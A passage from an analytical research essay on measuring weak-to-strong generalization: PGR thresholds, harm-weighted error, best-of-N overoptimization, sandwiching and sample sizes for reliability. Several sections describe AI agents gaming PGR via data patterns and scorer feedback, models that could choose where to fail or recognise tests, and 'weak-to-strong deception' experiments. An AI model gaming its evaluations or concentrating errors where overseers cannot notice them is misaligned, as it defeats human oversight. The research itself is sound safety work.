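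They concluded that the smaller test was reliable enough for their purposes. That may be true for comparing methods, since filtering still worked well on the larger test, but it is much less true for setting a threshold. They ran both tests on 13 versions of the student, each trained with different filter settings. Eight versions reached a PGR of at least 100% on the 500 questions, but only three did on the 5,000. One version fell from exactly 100% to 76%. They attribute the lower scores to the supervisor doing worse on the larger test, but this explains very little of the best student's fall from 127% to 107%. If the supervisor had kept its original score of 11.4%, that student's PGR would still have fallen to 109%. Most of the fall happened because the student's lead over the ceiling shrank to less than a point.

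Choosing the best of many versions makes this worse, because the top version's score is probably due partly to luck. Results also depended heavily on the filter setting. After the first round of training, the DeepSeek students' PGRs on MATH ranged from 120% with a lenient filter down to 7% with a strict one, which gave cleaner labels but threw out too many of the hard questions. The best setting differed between tasks, and the researchers had no automatic way of finding it. A developer without an answer key might train a student much worse than the one behind the headline result.

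### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

PGR is meaningless when the gap is negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B, which they expected to be the stronger model. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, Mistral scored 89.4% and Llama trained on correct labels scored 89.1%. Mistral also led by 2.9 points on a set of ethical judgements. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in such cases and leave those cells of their results blank.

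If they had filled in the missing PGR values for HellaSwag, a program that checked whether PGR was at least 0.8 would have rejected their best student and accepted a worse one. The ceiling scored 0.3 points below the supervisor, so PGR divides by a negative gap. The best student scored 90.0%, 0.6 points above the supervisor, which gives a PGR of −2. A student trained in the ordinary way scored 86.6%, 2.8 points below the supervisor, which gives a PGR of about +9.

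A barely positive gap between supervisor and ceiling is easier to miss than a negative one. With the same two models on GSM8K, the supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling 12.6%. Ordinary training brought the student down to 9.2%, 2.4 points below the supervisor, for a PGR of −2.43. All three models got around nine in ten problems wrong, and the size of the PGR reflects the one-point gap much more than the student's loss. If the test had favoured the supervisor by slightly more than a point, the PGR would have been positive.

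### What an average hides

Developers who worry about noise on one task may prefer to average over many, but an average can hide a task on which the student does worse than its supervisor. Guo and Yang's method puts each question to the supervisor in several forms and trains the student on the half of the questions that the supervisor answers most consistently. With Llama2-7B supervising Llama2-13B, PGR was 0.49 on HellaSwag, 0.91 on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects), −0.48 on the ethical judgements and 0.24 on GSM8K.

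The mean of these four scores is 0.29 and the median is 0.36. Dividing the total points gained on all four tasks by the total gap gives 0.44. All three are defensible summaries, so a rule about average PGR also has to specify how to calculate the average. A reader couldn't tell from any of them that the student did worse than its supervisor at ethical judgements, scoring 76.5% against 79.0%. If the developer wants the model for something that involves such judgements, that result matters most, and strong performance on MMLU doesn't make up for it.

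Medians can hide even larger failures. When Guo and Yang trained the same student on all of the supervisor's labels, without filtering, its PGR on the ethical judgements was −2.25, because accuracy fell to 67.2%. The median over the four tasks was still positive, at 0.22, and an even lower ethics score would not have changed it.

Burns and colleagues also used medians to summarise their 22 language tasks, including the figure of nearly 80% with the confidence loss. Their appendix shows the curves for every task, so readers can see the spread. But a rule requiring a median of 0.8 would not limit how badly a student could do on up to ten of the 22 tasks.

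### Gaming the score

People behave differently once a score decides whether they can release a product. Wen and colleagues could see this unusually clearly because their AI agents had a single goal, a higher PGR, and no reason to care how they reached it. Some agents raised their PGR in ways unrelated to learning from a weak supervisor, so those scores aren't evidence about weak supervision. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, picked out lucky training runs, and used feedback from the scoring system to learn about the answers. On the mathematics and code tasks, they did well without using either the weak labels or the strong model's own knowledge.

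The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks difficult to game, and none of them predicted what the agents would do. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting how many times an agent could submit its answers helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming the tasks.

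An engineering team can do a mild version of the same thing without bad intentions, by trying twenty settings and keeping the best, or by checking the answer key to decide when to stop training. Stopping this way added 15 points to PGR on OpenAI's language tasks, which would be enough to turn 0.65 into 0.80.

Most of these tricks also work on absolute error rates, but a developer can raise PGR in two additional ways. Training the comparison model badly lowers the ceiling, which raises PGR. Choosing a weaker supervisor could also raise it, provided the student's accuracy doesn't fall too much. For example, if a student is right 84% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.4 when the supervisor scores 80% and 0.85 when it scores 50%. Anyone who sets a PGR threshold would therefore have to specify the supervisor, the ceiling's training, the test questions and the number of attempts, as well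 as the percentage.

### Can better rules save the threshold?

Setting a separate PGR threshold for each task solves some of these problems, but it is equivalent to setting a limit on the student's error rate. The developer would choose a tolerated error rate, t, measure the supervisor and the ceiling, and use the formula above to find the PGR that the task requires. When the student's PGR is compared with that threshold, the supervisor's and ceiling's scores cancel out, and the comparison only tests whether the student is wrong on more than t of cases. Measuring the student's error rate directly gives the same answer without training an extra model for the ceiling or adding the noise in its score.

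Fresh test data is a better defense against gaming. An outside body could keep a test set sealed and let each developer use it once. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend that methods discovered by AI agents be tested on entirely new datasets. Changing the type of question is not enough. On mathematics and code, some of the methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on a second test set that the researchers had built to differ from the training data, presumably because it contained the same patterns. Sealed tests also become less reliable with use, because every result a developer sees reveals some information about the questions. Replacing the questions means paying experts for more correct answers.

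The simplest remedy is to report the error rate beside PGR. "PGR 127%, with 78% of answers wrong" could hardly mislead anyone. A developer could then use the error rate to decide whether the student is acceptable, and PGR to help tell whether a failure comes from the supervision or the model. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of cases, the student is wrong on 16%, and the error limit is 5%. If the ceiling is 90% accuracy, PGR is 0.8, and even perfect supervision would leave 10% wrong, so the developer probably needs a more capable model. If the ceiling is 98%, the same student has a PGR of 0.63, and better training on weak labels could in principle bring the error down to 2%.

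### Comparing the student with the alternatives

PGR also measures improvement from the supervisor's performance, but the developer's real alternative may be something else. Reporting an error rate alone doesn't fix this. In some of the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with much weaker supervisors played worse than the same large model had before any finetuning. On seven language tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as plain finetuning on weak labels, although finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either.

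Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, propose a second score for this purpose, the outperforming ratio. A developer usually has a few correct labels, which in these experiments go into training the supervisor. The alternative is to skip the supervisor and train the strong model on those few labels directly. The ratio compares the two:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the student

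Weak supervision was worth the trouble if the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, training directly on the correct labels would have given a better model for less computation. For example, if the student is wrong on 16% of cases, the ratio is 1.25 when the directly trained model is wrong on 20% and 0.75 when it is wrong on 12%. For tasks where the answer is a number, Dong and colleagues define error as the average squared distance from the true value, but the idea also applies to shares of wrong answers.

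A student can have a respectable PGR and still fail this comparison. Dong and colleagues show how in a simplified mathematical setting, where each model predicts the answer from a limited number of features. The supervisor picks up errors from noise in its few training labels. The student inherits the errors that lie in features it shares with the supervisor. The supervisor's errors in other features act like random noise, which averages out with enough weak labels. The student therefore does better when it shares fewer features with its supervisor.

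One of their simulated tasks has a supervisor with 200 relevant features and a student with 100. We can put these numbers into their formulas, assuming 400 correct labels, unlimited weak ones, and features good enough that noise is the only source of error. If the models share the equivalent of 10 features, PGR is about 0.95 and the outperforming ratio is about 6.7. If they share 90, PGR is about 0.55 and the ratio is about 0.74. In the second case, the student recovers more than half the gap, but the developer would have done better by training the stronger model directly on the correct labels. In the simulations, too, a student with a large overlap beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model.

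Unlike PGR, the outperforming ratio doesn't require a ceiling, so a developer needs only the few correct labels used for training and some more for testing. But it is still a relative score, so a ratio of 2 could mean that errors fell from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%. Both scores can also fall while the student is improving. This could happen in Dong and colleagues' simulations as they added correct labels, because the supervisor and the directly trained model were improving too. The ratio can help a developer decide whether to use weak supervision, but deciding whether to rely on the result still requires an absolute limit on error.

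### Supervision as a matter of degree

The required-PGR formula treats the supervisor's accuracy as fixed for a given task, but a human supervisor's accuracy depends partly on how much time the developer decides to give to review. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, makes this argument about scalable oversight, meaning techniques for judging whether an AI's actions are good even when the AI is very capable. In the case Shlegeris considers central, a person could eventually understand any one of the AI's actions after a long investigation, but there are too many actions to investigate them all. The developer has to decide how much human time to give each action, and that amount determines how subtle a problem the reviewers will catch. Shlegeris accepts that the case people usually picture, an AI whose actions no human could understand,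 also matters, but thinks it is less central.

If he is right, there is no natural line between tasks people can supervise and tasks they can't. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on a piece of code might judge it correctly 60% of the time, and the same reviewers with a full day might manage 80%. As in the earlier example, raising the reviewers' accuracy from 60% to 80% can lower PGR while making the student more accurate. A developer who had to meet a fixed PGR would therefore have an incentive to spend less on supervision, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

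Shlegeris also expects researchers to be able to label a few cases correctly themselves, though slowly and at great expense. A few hundred such labels might give an outperforming ratio as well as a rough error rate. They wouldn't help with actions so subtle that researchers couldn't determine whether they were safe even with the project's whole budget, and Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for those actions. But he thinks much of the risk will come from early models that aren't far beyond human ability, for which researchers could get these expensive labels.

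A threshold can still make sense, because a developer has to decide whether to use the model, and a limit on error can be strict even though supervision comes in degrees. But Burns and colleagues think that passing a test, whichever score it uses, would not be enough to justify relying on these methods when the stakes are high. Researchers would also have to understand when and why the methods work, and Burns and colleagues could not yet explain why plain finetuning does so much better on language tasks than on reward modelling.

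## Is it enough to know how often the model is still wrong?

Suppose a developer measures the student's errors directly instead of relying on PGR, and learns that it is wrong on exactly 1% of cases. Real tests give only estimates, but if the developer couldn't predict the harm even from an exact error rate, then measuring the rate more accurately won't be enough.

### When the rate is enough

Imagine the student will judge 10,000 cases, and each mistake costs one unit of harm, such as an hour of someone's time to put it right. Then:

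expected harm = number of uses × error rate × cost of an error

This comes to 10,000 × 0.01 × 1, or 100 hours. If the developer can spare 100 hours, the student is acceptable, and nobody needs to know how it was trained, which cases it gets wrong or why. This reasoning seems fine for a lot of routine work, where demanding more evidence would waste money.

The calculation assumes that the cases in use resemble those in the test, and that the errors do about equal harm or the developer at least knows the average harm. It also helps if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the average is still 100 mistakes, but the total in any one run can be very different. With independent errors, a run of 10,000 cases will have between about 80 and 120 mistakes 19 times out of 20. Suppose instead that the cases come in ten groups of 1,000 near-identical ones, and the student gets each group entirely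 right or entirely wrong. About nine times in ten it makes no mistakes, and the rest of the time it makes at least 1,000. The error rate is 1% in both situations, so a developer who could cope with 120 mistakes but not 1,000 would also want to know whether the errors come in groups.

### Errors that cost more than others

If 100 errors each do one unit of harm, the total is 100. If 99 of them do one unit and the last does 10,000, the total is 10,099, which is about a hundred times as much harm at the same error rate.

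The obvious remedy is to measure errors separately for each kind of case and weight them by the harm they do:

expected harm per use = sum over categories of (share of uses × error rate in that category × cost of an error there)

For example, suppose a student model reviews 10,000 pieces of code. A wrong judgement does one unit of harm in 9,900 of them and 1,000 units in the other 100, which handle passwords and payments. The table compares four possible students.

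| Student | Errors on routine code | Errors on sensitive code | Error rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| B | 99 | 1 | 1% | 1,099 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 1% | 20,080 |
| D | 200 | 0 | 2% | 200 |

A limit of 1% on errors would accept student C and reject student D, although C does a hundred times as much harm.

Weighting by harm fixes this if the developer can list the categories, estimate how much harm an error in each would cause, and collect enough test cases from the categories where errors are most harmful. Random sampling may not supply enough of these cases. A random test of 3,600 pieces of code would include only about 36 sensitive ones, too few to distinguish a student that is wrong on 1% of them from one that is wrong on 3%, so the developer would have to seek out sensitive code. Even then, the developer could miss a problem within a category, since the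 student might do well on payment code in general but badly on refunds.

Weighing one kind of mistake against another is also a judgement about people's lives and money, and testing the model can't settle it. But a developer who uses the plain error rate makes that judgement too, by treating every mistake as equally bad.

### Mistakes copied from the supervisor

Equally accurate supervisors can make mistakes on different cases, and a student can inherit some of its supervisor's mistakes. Which mistakes it inherits affects how much harm they do, because the supervisor is often supposed to catch them.

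Burns and colleagues measured copying through agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With plain finetuning, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and at every model size, and it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so the excess has to come from shared mistakes. More exactly:

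agreement − supervisor's accuracy = mistakes copied − new mistakes on questions the supervisor gets right

So when agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student is copying more mistakes than it is adding.

Take the earlier student that was right on 84% of cases, with a supervisor that was right on 60%, and suppose they agree on 70%. With two possible answers per case, these three figures fix everything else. Out of 100 cases:

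| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 57 | 27 |
| Student wrong | 3 | 13 |

If the supervisor reviews the student's work, it will object to 30 answers, 27 of which will be correct. It will approve 13 of the student's 16 mistakes. If the student's mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, it would approve only six or seven. A human reviewer can therefore miss many more mistakes from one student than from another with the same 16% error rate.

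The confidence loss, which trains the student partly towards its own best guesses, substantially reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor in these experiments. Most of the reduction came on questions the supervisor had got wrong, which is where a developer would want it. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so the student corrected more of its supervisor's mistakes than it repeated. The confidence loss also made it less important to stop training at the right moment. For students much larger than their supervisors, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop improved PGR by about 5 points, a third of the improvement under plain finetuning.

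A developer without an answer key can still measure agreement, so it is tempting to treat low agreement as a sign of a good student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier theoretical work that shows what is missing:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε)

Disagreement helps only if the leftover term, ε, is small. In the example above, the supervisor's error is 40 points and the disagreement is 30, which would suggest a student error of 10. The student's actual error is 16 points, because the student was wrong and the supervisor was right on 3 of the 30 disagreements, and each of those adds 2 points to the estimate. Without correct answers, the developer can count the disagreements but can't tell in how many of them the supervisor was right.

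Another approach is to use fewer weak labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a classifier estimates whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question, and training uses the supervisor's label only when the model doesn't seem to know. The method worked in all of the paper's experiments, though the strong and weak models differed only in size. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifier might be unreliable if strong models behave differently on questions their supervisors don't understand.

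### Choosing the highest score

Even a harm-weighted error rate is an average over the test cases. It stops applying when something selects unusual cases, as happens whenever a student's judgements are used to choose between outputs.

Suppose a language model writes answers and the student scores them. The student wrongly gives its top score to 1% of the answers, and no good answer scores as high. If the developer generates one answer, the chance of getting a wrongly top-scored one is 1%. If the developer generates several and keeps the one with the highest score, it is enough for one bad answer to be among them:

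chance of choosing a bad answer = 1 − 0.99^N

The chance of a bad answer is about 10% with N at 10, 63% at 100, and nearly 100% at 1,000. The student is still as accurate on ordinary answers, but the developer has searched through them for the ones the student overrates most.

This way of choosing is known as best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how badly it can go. They measure the result by its regret, which is how much worse the chosen answer is, on average and by its true quality, than an answer from some better way of responding to the same prompt. They measure the scoring model's error by squaring the difference between the score and the true quality and averaging over the answers the language model ordinarily produces. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and ε is the square root of that average, their upper limit on regret is roughly:

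regret ≤ C / N + √N × ε

This leaves out constants and a logarithm, and it applies once N is large enough compared with C. C measures how rarely the language model produces the answers that the better way of responding would give. For example, if the better way is to always give one particular answer, and the language model gives that answer once in 50 attempts, C is 50.

The C / N part falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The √N × ε part rises, because taking the best of N answers can make any particular answer up to N times as likely to be chosen, including answers that the scoring model badly overrates. By a standard inequality, this gives a factor of √N on the typical error. If ε is 0.01, √N × ε is 0.1 when N is 100 and 1, the whole range from worst to best, when N is 10,000.

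An upper limit doesn't show that the damage ever gets that bad, so Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the worst-case regret. For any ε up to a quarter and any reasonably large N, there is a case in which the scoring error is at most ε, good answers are not especially rare, and regret still grows at about the rate √N × ε. In this case, the scoring model overrates answers that the language model seldom produces. A scoring model that only marked down already poor answers would do no damage here. But the average error doesn't show which kind of mistakes a model makes, so a low average can't guarantee low regret.

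A cleverer way of choosing helps, but only up to a point. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there is a case with regret of at least ¼ × √C × ε. If the good answer appears once in 2,500 attempts and ε, the typical scoring error, is 0.01, regret can be 0.125, more than twelve times that error. How much scoring error is tolerable therefore depends partly on the language model that produces the answers, which is separate from the student.

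They also tested best-of-N on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using an openly available scoring model. As N increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The scores of the chosen answers stayed high, so a developer watching only the scores would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits how much a high score can count. It works roughly as follows.

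1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Use the scores to set a threshold, and ignore answers that fall below it.
3. Choose among the others at random, with an answer's chances proportional to how far its score is above the threshold.

A setting called β controls how cautious the rule is. We can apply their formula to the earlier example by supposing that the bad 1% of answers score 1 and all the others score 0.5. With β at 0.1, the rule picks a bad answer about 6% of the time, however many answers the developer generates. With β at 0.5, the figure is about 2%. In their experiments, accuracy under this rule stayed essentially level or improved as N grew.

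The drawback of this protection is that the rule can't distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones. If the top-scoring 1% had really been the best answers, it would still have picked one of them only 6% of the time. The best value of β also depends on the scoring error and on C, and a developer may not know either. But any firm limit on how hard a system can search for high scores is useful, because it makes the tested error rate a somewhat better guide to the errors that reach users.

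### Failures that a model could place

The errors discussed so far fall wherever training and selection happen to put them, but a sufficiently capable model might also be able to control where it fails. UK AISI's alignment team raises this possibility in its research agenda. The team hopes to prove that certain kinds of training produce a model that answers honestly at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε is now a small share of failures. Standard learning theory treats those failures as scattered at random over the data, but UK AISI says the worst case for safety is a model that can strategically choose where they occur.

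Suppose that 5 of the 10,000 pieces of code in the earlier example control something so important that a single wrong approval would be a disaster. If the student makes errors at random on 1% of the code, the chance that it gets at least one of those five wrong is about 5%. A student that recognised all five and wrongly approved them would be certain to cause a disaster. If it were right about everything else, its error rate would be 0.05%, one twentieth of the rate of the student with random errors.

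Weighting errors by harm would catch this if the test included such cases and the model behaved the same way on them as in real use. But a model that can choose where it fails might also recognise a test. So the objection applies to any measured error rate, even one carefully broken down by category.

Researchers have looked for a related behavior in weakly supervised students, and they call it weak-to-strong deception.

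### Experiments on weak-to-strong deception

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether students fail most where their supervisors lack knowledge. The students learned to pick the harmless one of two responses to a prompt. The researchers used 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 labelled by the supervisor and 4,000 for testing, and compared students trained in three ways.

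- A student in the no-conflict group learned only from the supervisor's labels about harmlessness.
- With explicit conflict, training also pushed the student further towards the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way.
- With implicit conflict, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses. Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness when someone asks for help with something harmful.

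The conflicting goal made students get some cases wrong that the no-conflict student got right. Yang and colleagues wanted to know where those new errors fell. They counted a case as known to a model if a version of that model trained on correct labels gave the right answer at least 75% probability. Their deception score is:

deception score = new errors on cases the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all new errors

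In the first set of experiments, with GPT-2 models and two larger OPT models, all scores were around 0.2 or higher. Some passed 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores were higher when the student was more capable and when the supervisor was less capable. The pattern held when the researchers moved the 75% cut-off to between 70% and 85%, and when students learned only which response the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was. It also appeared with Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

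Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, because the errors it counts are the ones a supervisor most needs the student to avoid. But random errors would also give a score above zero. If 20% of the cases that the no-conflict student got right were known only to the strong model, and new errors fell at random among all the cases that student got right, the score would be about 0.2. Their comparison of students supervised by the largest GPT-2 is better evidence. As students became more capable, the share of cases known only to the strong model grew, but the deception score grew faster. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

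A less alarming explanation is that a competing goal would change the student's answers first where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student had no representation of what its supervisor knows. The supervisor's labels in those cases are often wrong or close to 50%, so they do little to reinforce the right answer. The example that Yang and colleagues give in detail fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity. The supervisor gave the harmless response a probability of 43%, and the strong model trained on correct labels gave it 99%. The no-conflict student was barely right, at 53%. After training on helpfulness data as well, the student gave it 30%.

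The attempts to lower the deception score are also consistent with this. Yang and colleagues thought that students might be learning their supervisors' limits from a mix of right and wrong labels, so they removed every example on which the supervisor gave the correct answer less than 75% probability. Deception scores didn't improve. They suspect that students have some deeper way of detecting what supervisors don't know. But removing those examples also removes the training signal from the area where the errors occur, so there is even less to keep the student's answers correct there. Giving uncertain labels less weight didn't help much either. Bootstrapping, with a medium-sized model between supervisor and student, lowered the scores consistently, but they remained well above zero.

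Yang and colleagues also looked for deception in students that had no conflicting goal, by comparing them with strong models trained on correct labels. They found a similar pattern at a lower level, but acknowledge that wrong labels from the supervisor could produce it without any tendency to deceive. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so some differences between individual scores may be noise.

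None of this shows that a student intended to mislead anyone, but even without such intent, it is bad news for a developer deciding whether to rely on a student. Ordinary training pressures can shift errors to where the supervisor is least able to notice them, without raising the total number of errors much.

### Newer results on where errors fall

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. Their blind-spot deception score is the share of all the student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is unsure. In their main results, the student is confidently wrong if it gives the right answer less than 25% probability, and the supervisor is unsure if it gives the right answer between 25% and 75%.

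The experiments used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The supervisor and the student were trained either by finetuning on preferred responses or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the supervisor learned from human preferences and the student learned from the supervisor's preferences.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | Score on PKU-SafeRLHF | Score on HH-RLHF |
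|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Finetuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Finetuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Finetuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

Confident mistakes on cases where the supervisor was unsure made up nearly half of the student's errors in the worst combination and 1 in 500 in the best. The worst combination differed between the two datasets, so a developer couldn't pick a safe training method from these results and use it everywhere.

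Osooli and colleagues calculated an upper limit on each student's average squared error. On HH-RLHF, the limits for the two students trained with reinforcement learning were almost the same, at 0.174 and 0.170, but the share of blind-spot errors was more than twice as high in one as in the other. The student with the highest limit on that dataset, 0.249, had a share of only 0.040. This suggests that a summary of overall error can miss a large difference in where the errors fall. It doesn't prove that two equally accurate students differed in this way, because an upper limit is not an error rate.

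The researchers' best candidate for an early warning sign was how widely the student's confidence varied. It had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot score across the eight combinations, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Some of this correlation probably follows from the definitions. A student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong, so it will have a low blind-spot score whatever its other faults. Osooli and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and they didn't test whether choosing students with less variable confidence would reduce blind spots.

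Their score still has one practical advantage: it needs correct labels for a test set but no ceiling model, so a developer could report it next to the error rate with little extra work. Errors in these blind spots are also easier to deal with than confidently copied ones. The developer can send cases to an expert if the supervisor marks them as uncertain, but nothing flags the cases where the supervisor is confident and wrong.

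### Worst-case tests and limits on harm

One reply to all these objections is to assume the worst about the errors. If no single error can do more than 50 units of harm, then 100 errors can't do more than 5,000, wherever they fall and whatever caused them. The developer needs only a reliable cap on the harm per error and on the number of errors, not categories of error or a theory of the model's motives. In a low-stakes setting, where people can find and correct mistakes before they add up to serious harm, the cap on harm per error may be low enough that the error rate is all the developer needs to decide whether to rely on the model. If each error could do 10,000 units of harm, the same 100 errors could do a million, and almost any student would be ruled out on a worst-case estimate.

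The number of errors is the less certain part of this calculation, because it can rise far above what the test predicted if the model chooses when to fail or if a search selects for high scores. Developers can limit the search. To detect a model that chooses when to fail, they can look for failures deliberately instead of sampling cases at random. UK AISI describes a demanding version of such a test for training methods. A red team tries to make the method fail by first training a model to have bad goals, using any data and techniques within a computing budget. Other researchers then apply the method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

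Red-team testing is stronger evidence than a low average error rate because someone has tried to produce the dangerous errors. But it covers only what the red team thought of and had the resources to try, and bad goals that people deliberately put into a model may be easier or harder to remove than any that arise on their own.

UK AISI also suggests reducing how much depends on any one answer, for instance by averaging over many outputs. If a student is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five answers is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if the student gives the same wrong answer to a given case every time, the error rate is still 1%. Repeated answers from one model may well share mistakes, especially those copied from the same supervisor. UK AISI presents averaging as a simple starting point and says that high-stakes uses, where even one dishonest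 answer could be dangerous, will need something more robust.

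## Can the remaining error be estimated when nobody has the right answers?

A developer needs correct answers to the test questions to count a student's mistakes, weigh them by harm or find out where they occur. On the tasks that weak supervision is meant for, people can't reliably supply those answers. Burns and colleagues list as open questions whether developers could estimate a student's error without labels, or measure error on smaller models and extrapolate it across many orders of magnitude of scale. Developers can also pay experts to answer a sample of hard questions, or test the student on easy questions and infer how it does on hard ones.

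### What unlabelled cases can't reveal

Unlabelled cases are usually cheap to collect, so a developer can have the student answer millions of them. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves that this can't replace the labels needed to determine the right answer. Suppose experts have labelled 100 pieces of code, and two different rules for spotting unsafe code both fit all 100 labels. The rules disagree only about some code that handles refunds, and the student follows the first rule. The student makes no mistakes if that rule is correct, but if the second is correct, it is wrong wherever the two differ. Its answers are the same in both cases, so the developer needs more labels on refund code, rather than more answers from the student, to find out which rule is correct.

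An assumption about the correct rule can partly replace labels. Talwar shows that if the rule belongs to certain simple mathematical families, an evaluator can get a useful estimate of the model's error from a moderate number of labels and extra questions to the model. The evaluator uses the model's answers on related cases to work out what a nearby rule from that family would answer, then checks that rule against the labels. Nobody has a comparable description of what makes code safe, so a developer would have to make a cruder assumption.

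An estimate can be far off if it rests on a wrong assumption. *CAVA* (2026) describes a method that flags suspect labels in image datasets and estimates, without true labels, what share of the flagged labels really are suspect. The estimate assumes that errors follow a uniform pattern. On synthetic benchmarks, where that assumption held, the estimate came within 1.5 percentage points of the measured value. On human-labelled benchmarks, it was 15 to 57 points too low because the errors clustered on ambiguous images. These underestimates erred on the safe side for the method's purpose, but a developer can't count on the error being in that direction.

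Some errors show up without labels. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether a student's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a developer asks about 1,000 pieces of code, first whether each is safe and then whether it is unsafe, and the student's two answers conflict for 30 of them. At least 30 of the 2,000 answers, or 1.5%, must be wrong. But the check misses any dangerous code that the student calls safe under every wording. It therefore gives only a minimum error rate, which may be enough to reject a student but can't confirm that its error rate is low enough.

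### Borrowing answers from experts

Sometimes the people who supervise a model can't judge its answers but somebody else can. Researchers use this in a design called sandwiching, which Burns and colleagues trace to a 2021 proposal by Cotra. The researchers choose a task that specialists can do but that neither non-experts nor the model can do well alone. The non-experts supervise or work with the model, and the researchers use the specialists' answers only to grade the result.

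Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early trial on MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects, and on questions about long texts that participants had limited time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. The models of 2022 are long out of date, and this design stops working for a task once a model can do it unaided, so researchers have to keep finding harder tasks.

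Sandwiching could improve on most PGR experiments because its supervisors are people and make human mistakes. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether their results hold when, for example, third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. In both designs, the researchers have the correct answers, so they can report the student's error rate as well as its PGR.

But the answer key is only as accurate as the specialists, who make many mistakes on some tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people with PhDs or studying for them can get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. Where experts can't judge the answers, sandwiching gives no error rate. It can still show that a supervision method worked when the supervisors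 knew less than the model, which is some reason for optimism about harder tasks.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose experts can answer the questions perfectly, and a developer wants to show that the student is wrong on no more than 0.1% of cases. If the student's error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

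upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / n, with 95% confidence

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no mistakes, 300 cases support a limit of 1%, 3,000 support 0.1%, and 30,000 support 0.01%. The few hundred labels that Shlegeris thought researchers could collect on hard tasks would support a limit of about 1% at best.

A good student will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a mistake. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about 0.007%. The developer can allow for one mistake by planning a test of about 4,700 cases, or two mistakes with about 6,300, but must choose the size before seeing the results, because extending a failed test until it passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

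The cases must also be independent. If the student gets whole groups of near-identical cases right or wrong together, as in the earlier example, 3,000 cases in ten groups count as only ten independent cases. Ten cases with no errors rule out only error rates above about 26%.

Old test questions are another problem, because the student may have seen them in training. Talwar proves that right answers to such questions are generally very little evidence of performance on new ones, since a student could have memorised the answers and be wrong everywhere else. The exception is when the same few questions keep coming up in use. A transit agency's chatbot should know the price of a monthly pass, and it doesn't matter whether it memorised the answer. Memorised answers won't help a student judge unfamiliar code, so its developer needs to test it on new cases.

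Testing alone is not a practical way to show very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993 about software whose failure could kill people. To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years. They also pointed out that if we start with no idea of a program's failure rate and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Evidence about how carefully the developers worked, or about earlier programs, seemed to them too weak to make up for the missing test hours.

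AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they don't have to wait 300,000 years. But a student's mistakes in judging code are usually harder to notice than failures in aircraft software, because somebody has to work out whether each judgment was correct. If each check takes an expert a full day, a test of 30,000 cases would take more than a century of one person's working time.

### Mistakes in the answer key

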